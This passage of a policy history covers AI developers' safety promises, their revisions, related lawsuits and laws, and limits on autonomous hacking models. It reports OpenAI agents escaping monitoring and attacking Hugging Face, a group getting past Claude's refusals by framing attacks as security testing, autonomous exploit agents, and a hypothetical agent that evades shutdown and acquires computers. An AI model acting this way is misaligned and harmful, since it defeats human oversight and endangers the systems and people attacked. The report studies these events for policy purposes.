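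On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. It reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would build in others. The court also found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's speech, had caused the designation.

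This reasoning matters to any developer that promises to limit its models, because it treats the limit itself as evidence of risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the reasoning could apply well beyond AI, perhaps to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but unlike Trump's order, it does not ban Claude from the whole government.

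On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and complained that its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. The prohibitions he described are broader than the two that the California court found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

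### What the rivals accepted

Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, accepting use for all lawful purposes. The contract, which cited Directive 3000.09, barred the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed these rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen them by revising its policy. But the directive has never required a person to approve each strike. After criticism, OpenAI added explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans.

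Google, which had withdrawn an earlier ban on weapons work, reportedly agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Its contract reportedly discouraged autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate" human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had also reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from all three to replace Claude.

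OpenAI and Google thus borrowed some of the language of Anthropic's limit but left out the part that could have stopped the customer. Anthropic probably had some influence on that language, since the whole industry was watching its dispute, but the firms also had employees to satisfy. The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google staff writing in a personal capacity. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for a lasting norm in such professional loyalties, but so far both companies have signed the contracts.

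Anthropic kept its own limit when doing so was costly and a powerful customer was threatening it, which was a harder test than most of the promises in this history faced. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has established that figure, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The punishment did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in a record share offering in November, and some customers and recruits may have liked it better for refusing. A smaller firm that depended on military contracts would have found the same promise much harder to keep.

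It is unclear whether the limit changed what the military did. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and outsiders cannot tell whether it respected the two conditions. It can also turn to suppliers that never imposed them. Anthropic's best protection may have been that it was hard to replace. Lin noted that even after the ban, the government was discussing using Anthropic's hacking model Mythos in sensitive settings.

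## Developers' promises, 2018 to 2026: kept, copied, withdrawn or made law

Anthropic kept its two conditions when the Pentagon threatened to punish it. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons was broader, and Google withdrew it in 2025 without facing any such threat.

### Google and weapons

In 2017, Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

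The promise had some effect on what Google did. The company let its Maven contract expire, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won the contract anyway. Other companies took over the work on Maven, so Google's refusal mainly changed who did it.

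In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford sees signs that Google was returning to national security work in 2021, when it joined Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. Google later dismissed employees who protested against the contract. In February 2025 it removed its exclusions on weapons and surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

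In 2018 military AI was a small market, and Google had more to lose from angry engineers than from a missed contract. By 2025 the market was much larger and Google's rivals were already serving it, so the temptation to break the promise had grown, as in the game of restraint described earlier. Wildeford says the change may have been justified and, if so, would show that voluntary promises can be usefully flexible. But he adds that companies often make bold ethical promises while the public is watching and quietly drop them when their interests change.

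### OpenAI, GPT-2 and the military

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

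OpenAI did what it had said it would do with GPT-2, but anyone could download an equivalent model only about six months later. The delay also set no firm precedent, since Salesforce released a slightly larger model in full that September. Most leading American developers later kept their best models' weights private, but they also made money by selling access to those models, so GPT-2's example explains little of that choice. GPT-2 more plausibly had influence through the people who worked on it. Amodei helped create it before he left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which withheld Mythos Preview seven years after GPT-2.

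Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy also prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted those words, though it still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to make the rules clearer and to allow national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, on defences against drones, and in 2026 it accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard. OpenAI could describe each step as a small extension of the last. Nobody outside the company had to agree to any of them, and it lost no major customer over the deletion.

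### Scoring the White House commitments

Promises to a government might last longer than a company's own rules. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
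3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. report what their models can do and where they fall short;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

In these commitments, the companies did not promise to withhold a capability or say what they would do if a test went badly. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that signed it had to do very little until it built such a model. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

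Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the commitments' wording. They answered these for the 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The companies' average score was 53%.

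| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The early signatories scored higher, as a selection effect would predict. Both of the 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments. The exception was Inflection, which signed in the first group but scored below the second group's average, after Microsoft had hired away most of its staff. The other six companies in the first group all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, and averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone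 else. Being a large developer of advanced models therefore predicts a high score better than signing early does.

Some of the marks were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Fourteen got full marks for identifying AI-generated sound and images, but many had no models that produced either. Scores were much lower where compliance would have brought a company little publicity or given outsiders some influence. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was either 17% or 23%, because the paper's abstract and its detailed scores are inconsistent about Palantir.

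A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that a company broke its promise. Except for the commitment on reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. A point can also mislead, as when Meta earned one for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

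The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that refused to sign. If OpenAI would have tested its models for dangerous abilities anyway, its 83% reflects the kind of company it was rather than the effect of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not otherwise have done. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments and what it had done about each, but someone else still needs to check a company's account of its own compliance.

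### How safety frameworks spread

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further than those of 2023. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a frontier safety framework explaining how they would do this by the Paris summit in February 2025.

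Anthropic published a policy on when it would restrict the development or deployment of its models in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These early versions, which the Carnegie Endowment primer compares, differed in how firmly they committed each company to stop. Under OpenAI's policy, the company could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Anthropic committed to pause development or deployment whenever its safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind said it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", and would choose safeguards case by case.

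Many more frameworks appeared around the Paris summit. Wildeford lists those from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Some signatories had published nothing by the deadline. In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Most of the policies cover similar dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. They usually also specify when the company will test a model, how it will protect the weights and the conditions for delaying a release. They differ more on when to halt development.

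The spread of these frameworks has some features of a norm cascade by Finnemore and Sikkink's criteria. The leading American developers, whose adoption mattered most, all published frameworks within about 18 months. But they were meeting a shared deadline, as governments were when they signed the landmine treaty, and most were still well below their own thresholds. A framework is also partly a reporting format, and companies gain from using the same one as their peers, much as the players in Centola's experiment gained from using the same name. The spread is therefore weak evidence that developers had accepted the part of the promise that would be hard to keep.

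Better evidence comes from 2025, when some models approached the thresholds. In May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent. Neither company had proof that its model was that dangerous, and the safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked harmless requests. The frameworks probably contributed to these decisions, since both companies took the steps their policies prescribed. But both released their models on time, and a company worried about lawsuits or bad publicity might have added the same safeguards without a framework.

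### What Chinese companies copied

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two are closely similar and some of the wording is identical. In both texts, companies promise to test models for severe threats, be open about the models' abilities and limits, and set up teams responsible for safety. The Chinese text has more on data security and also includes a specific promise about open-source models.

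It puts much less emphasis on red lines, the main point of the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that the Chinese government was trying to show support for the AI industry after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and may have found red lines too restrictive. The Chinese companies thus adopted the practices that most developers could accept and largely left out the promise to stop. This looks more like selective imitation than a cascade, at least for limits on capabilities.

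That could still matter, because industry pledges in China have sometimes come before regulation. The text came from an industry alliance guided by the ministry for industry and from a think tank under the same ministry. Singer says the alliance's self-discipline pledge and recommendations from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He also notes that China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before endorsing the international one, so that the idea has Chinese roots. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Beijing consultancy published a framework that did contain red lines. A research laboratory gives up less by setting red lines than would a company like DeepSeek, whose business depends on releasing models that anyone can download.

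### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the model for much of this, and its pledge to pause was the strictest part. Shortly before the company applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025, it narrowed the corresponding security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Critics objected to the timing. Anthropic could reply that the change made the standard more realistic, but a promise is less useful if the company can revise it to match what it has achieved.

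Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised more disclosure, including regular reports on its models' risks and a published plan for improving its safeguards, with outside review in some cases.

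The company gave several reasons. The science of testing was less clear than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not adopted rules as quickly as it had expected in 2023. Some of the security measures it had planned for its most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

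Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to raise the alarm. A simpler objection is that competitors already existed in 2023, and a promise to stop matters mainly when stopping would put the company behind. The new version calls for Anthropic to consider a delay only when it is in the lead, which is when a delay would hurt it least, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is.

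Anthropic's argument is reasonable as an account of what would make the world safer. If its pause had no effect on anyone else, the only result might be the loss of one of the more cautious developers. But this was also the best argument against the pledge in 2023, and the company still asked employees, customers and regulators to rely on the pledge. The pledge became harder to keep as the business grew, which is a mild case of Patell and Guest's power shift problem.

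Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused general release of its new frontier models and delayed training the next one. The pause followed a year of serious incidents across the industry. No binding commitment required it, which weakens the case that the old pledge was needed. But in February outsiders could not have counted on Anthropic to pause, and the company could end the pause just as freely.

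### Learning or drifting?

A company may loosen its promises because it has learned something or because it has got used to the risk. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue that AI developers are prone to getting used to the risk. They borrow the idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA became more willing to accept the erosion. Before the last launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when someone should have had to prove that it was safe.

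Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that produce such drift even when nobody is reckless or dishonest: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, information that does not reach decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence. They find all four in AI development. In particular, developers write their own safety policies, test their own models against them and decide whether they have complied. They compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

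Barkett and colleagues admit that they have not shown this is happening. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that the revisions to safety policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. To tell learning from drift, they propose collecting every version of the policies, coding whether each change made them stricter or looser, and comparing the dates with safety findings and competitive events. Nobody has yet done this. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, whereas if they are drifting, the rules should loosen over time and changes should follow what competitors do.

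When the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA, researchers had evidence that the organisms were safer than they had feared. Google cited no comparable evidence about weapons in 2025, only competition and geopolitics. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That looks like drift by the paper's criteria, although OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

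Anthropic's version 3.0 is harder to classify, because the company gave both kinds of reason. It had learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, without learning that its models were safe. Matching revisions to the nearest event can also mislead. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so a researcher using that method would probably attribute the revision to the Pentagon, but a policy that long must have been in preparation well before then.

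### What lawmakers took from the promises

If lawmakers make a promise a legal duty, a company can't quietly withdraw it. California did this for frontier safety frameworks with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish and follow a framework if they train models with more than a specified amount of computing and earn more than $500 million a year. The framework must cover how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they will do about that risk and how they protect the model's weights. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

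The leading companies had already promised something like each of these elements except the penalties. SB 53 made publishing a framework a legal requirement but left the contents to each company. It does not set the thresholds or require anyone to stop at one. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but did not prevent the change.

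New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the final version followed California's approach and dropped that prohibition, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois's SB 315 also builds on published frameworks.

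The European Union kept more of the original idea. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must define levels of risk in advance and decide which are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. These requirements are close to what the sixteen companies promised at Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

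These laws and the code are the best evidence that early promises can influence later actors. Legislators could use tested terms, and if a company called the rules unworkable, they could point to competitors that already followed them. Wildeford compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards voluntarily before the government made them compulsory. Legislators might have regulated AI without the companies' promises, but probably by different means. A stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for some catastrophes.

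The companies also influenced what the laws contain. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the bill, alleged that OpenAI had written to the governor to try to "gut" it. He said OpenAI wanted an exemption for companies that work with the federal government on testing. OpenAI said it had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. Companies can more easily accept a law that requires them to keep doing what they already do. Such a law mainly constrains companies that lag behind or might later want to stop.

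Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November 2026, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The federal government had also repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, so the state laws may not last.

### California sues over OpenAI's assurances

A promise can also have legal force without a new law, if breaking it amounts to deceiving the public. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims.

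The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI left safeguards out of its experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

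The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants the court to find that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so a developer that had never made a safety promise could face it too.

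California is asking for court orders against the conduct, the return of money gained through unfair competition and any profits from it, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The orders would in effect make OpenAI's assurances legally binding. They would require the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

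The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each deceptive statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants. The penalty was that large because the company had made so many misleading communications.

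Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents, but International Business Times UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would settle this, and accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major developers had found. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Similar incidents at other developers could help OpenAI argue that its testing met industry standards, but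 they are a weaker answer to the claim of deception, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

By late November no court had ruled on California's allegations. Florida had already tried this approach in June, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. California's suit applies the same approach to promises about how a developer tests its models before the public uses them.

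If California wins on deception, developers will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones, since a company can't mislead the public about safeguards it never mentioned. Other rules limit how far they can do this. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework. Wildeford adds that courts judging negligence often consider what similar companies normally do, so a safety practice that most developers have adopted could be used against one that promised nothing.

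## Limits on AI that can attack computer systems by itself, 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had policies on AI hacking before their models could hack well enough for the policies to matter. By September 2026 each company had a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws with little help, and had to decide what its policy required. Rivals, criminals and governments were also making decisions about this capability, so one can compare those who had declared a limit with those who had not.

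### What the systems can do

In an autonomous offensive cyber operation, an AI model plans an intrusion and carries it out without a person directing each step. This goes beyond helping a hacker by writing a convincing email or explaining a piece of code. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe the usual design as a loop in which the model makes a plan, chooses a tool, uses it, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The model can chain dozens of actions this way.

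In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets worldwide. Claude had been trained to refuse such requests, but the group got around this by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, sets a much higher bar in its 2026 report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents." Its researchers explain in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* that such an agent could run an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. Their example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence took the security clearance files of millions of people.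 Besides breaking in, the agent would have to find computers to run on, pay for or steal them, coordinate its copies and keep defenders from shutting it down. The researchers think this could be feasible before the end of the decade, though they admit that extrapolating current trends has obvious limitations.

Models have improved quickly at hacking. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that the leading models scored close to zero on expert-level challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the model solved 73% of the Institute's expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a deliberately flawed system. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it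 struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. The results are therefore better evidence of danger to a small company with old software than to a bank with a good security team.

### What the frameworks promised and what the companies did

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. As Just Security paraphrases it, a High model can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. OpenAI could release such a model only with adequate safeguards. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. If a model reached that threshold, OpenAI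 would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for a Critical model.

Anthropic promised much less. Its October 2024 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them. The company said only that it would consider tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced hacking skills.

When the capability arrived, Anthropic did more than this policy required. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and in June it gave access to about 150 more organisations in fifteen countries, bringing the total to more than 200. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 that month, while keeping Mythos 5 for selected customers. This didn't break Anthropic's promise, which covered only Mythos Preview, and the company had said it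 hoped to release other models of the same class once it had better safeguards. But the public waited only about two months for a successor, which was released with safeguards against dangerous work.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In July it limited the release of GPT-5.6. In August it paused work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability. In September it declared GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it, but limited its advanced hacking functions to selected users.

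Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on which version of its rules is applied. Under the 2023 rules, it could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI could argue that Astra met this condition because ordinary customers could not use its most dangerous functions. Under the 2025 rules, it had to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused, then decided within weeks that it could go ahead. OpenAI had put off writing the standard for Critical safeguards when it adopted the 2025 rules, so it could decide what was adequate while a nearly finished model was waiting to go on sale.

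"Reinterpreted" is probably the fairest description. In 2023, most readers would have taken "critical" to mean a level at which OpenAI would stop, but by 2026 it meant a level at which the company would sell the model without some of its functions. Selling a restricted model may be sensible if the safeguards work, since it can be useful for many things besides hacking. The framework also seems to have made some difference, because the pause and the restriction are roughly the steps it called for. However, the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI another reason for caution.

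### How much time withholding a model can buy

A developer that withholds a model delays access only until someone else releases an equally capable one. Open-weight models matter most because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute put two open-weight Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November.

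The restriction itself may have caused less delay than that. Let L be the open-weight lag in months, s the time until a rival company sells unrestricted access to an equally good model, and r the time Anthropic would have taken to release the model anyway. The restriction then adds

min(L, s) − r

months, or nothing if the result is negative. The figures for r and s in this table are invented.

| Assumptions | Delay if L = 4 | Delay if L = 7 |
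|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would have released at once, and no rival sells an equal model before the open-weight one | 4 months | 7 months |
| Anthropic would have spent two months on safeguards anyway | 2 months | 5 months |
| Anthropic would have released at once, but a rival sells an equal model after three months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic would have spent two months on safeguards, and a rival sells an equal model after three | 1 month | 1 month |

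Imitation matters most when a rival would otherwise have released its model first. If the rival three months behind also restricts its model, the delay rises from three months to between four and seven. OpenAI's limits on Astra may have extended the delay that Anthropic began, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them. Even if every American company restricted its models, the delay would end when an open-weight developer caught up. Chinese companies omitted most of the language about red lines from their 2024 safety commitments, and they have a commercial reason to keep publishing their weights.

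The length of the lag is uncertain. If a developer tunes a model to do well on tests, its score understates how far behind it is in practice. Withholding a model could also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't train models on its answers. Theft of the weights would end the lag immediately, and theft becomes harder to prevent as more organisations get access. An open-weight developer might also decide to keep a very capable model private, and running such a model can be too expensive for many of the people who could download it.

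How much the extra months help depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If every two months they fix half of the remaining flaws that the model can find, a quarter would remain after four months and about 9% after seven. If they need six months to fix half, 63% would remain after four months and 45% after seven. Anthropic's partners maintain some of the world's most widely used software, so they may write fixes fairly quickly, but their customers still have to install them.

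### What criminals did in the meantime

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google had for the first time seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

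The evidence came from a server that its operator had left exposed. It hosted a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web software before and after an update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it. The server also held data stolen from victims and ordinary hacking tools, so the stolen data does not prove that the AI carried out those break-ins. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Judging by the victims, the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, so a person may still have been choosing the targets.

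An update shows an attacker where to look, whereas Mythos Preview was alarming because it could find flaws that nobody knew about. Exploit_agent used several leading commercial models and some that ran locally, and nothing in the press reports suggests that its operator had a restricted one. Models that were already available seem to have been good enough for this kind of attack, so withholding the best model could not have prevented it.

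Attackers also get commercial models by stealing other people's access. In 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated cases in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a day on a victim's account. Underground shops resell stolen access. Rules about who may buy a model have limited use if criminals can take over legitimate customers' accounts, though Google did not report that anyone had obtained Mythos Preview or Astra's restricted functions this way.

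On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool that various attackers had been using since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's warning that the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. A four-month lag behind Mythos Preview would also have ended in August, probably by coincidence, because ARTEX is a framework for directing a model and not a new model.

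Google had a commercial interest in describing the threat. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) shows that Google promoted its own AI defence system alongside its report. The report's findings are more modest than Google's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". The tools found and exploited simple flaws and left traces that made them easier to catch. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of AI-written attacks that did not work appeared online.

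Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. This could mean attackers were using AI to find flaws, but defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks. If defenders with restricted models find more flaws, they will publish more fixes, and a system like exploit_agent can work from each one. Organisations that install updates slowly could then be worse off for a while.

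### Governments as users

The United States government accepted controls on who gets a powerful hacking model, but did not agree to refrain from using one. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, a month before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the government promised to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption", where "disruption" includes attacks on an adversary's systems. It also promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *White house establishes program to allow private sector to engage* (2026).

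Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* says that reporting in June suggested Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. If the reporting is right, this did not break Anthropic's two conditions for military use. The federal court in California that heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon described the contract terms as permitting offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had presented the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a way to help defenders, and an outsider could reasonably have thought that was the restriction's purpose. The restriction limited who could use the model for attacks, and it apparently allowed at least one intelligence agency to do so.

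That month the government also imposed its own restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The order in effect disabled both models for every customer. By early July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. American policy was thus a little like that of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but without the consent that the treaty's other members gave.

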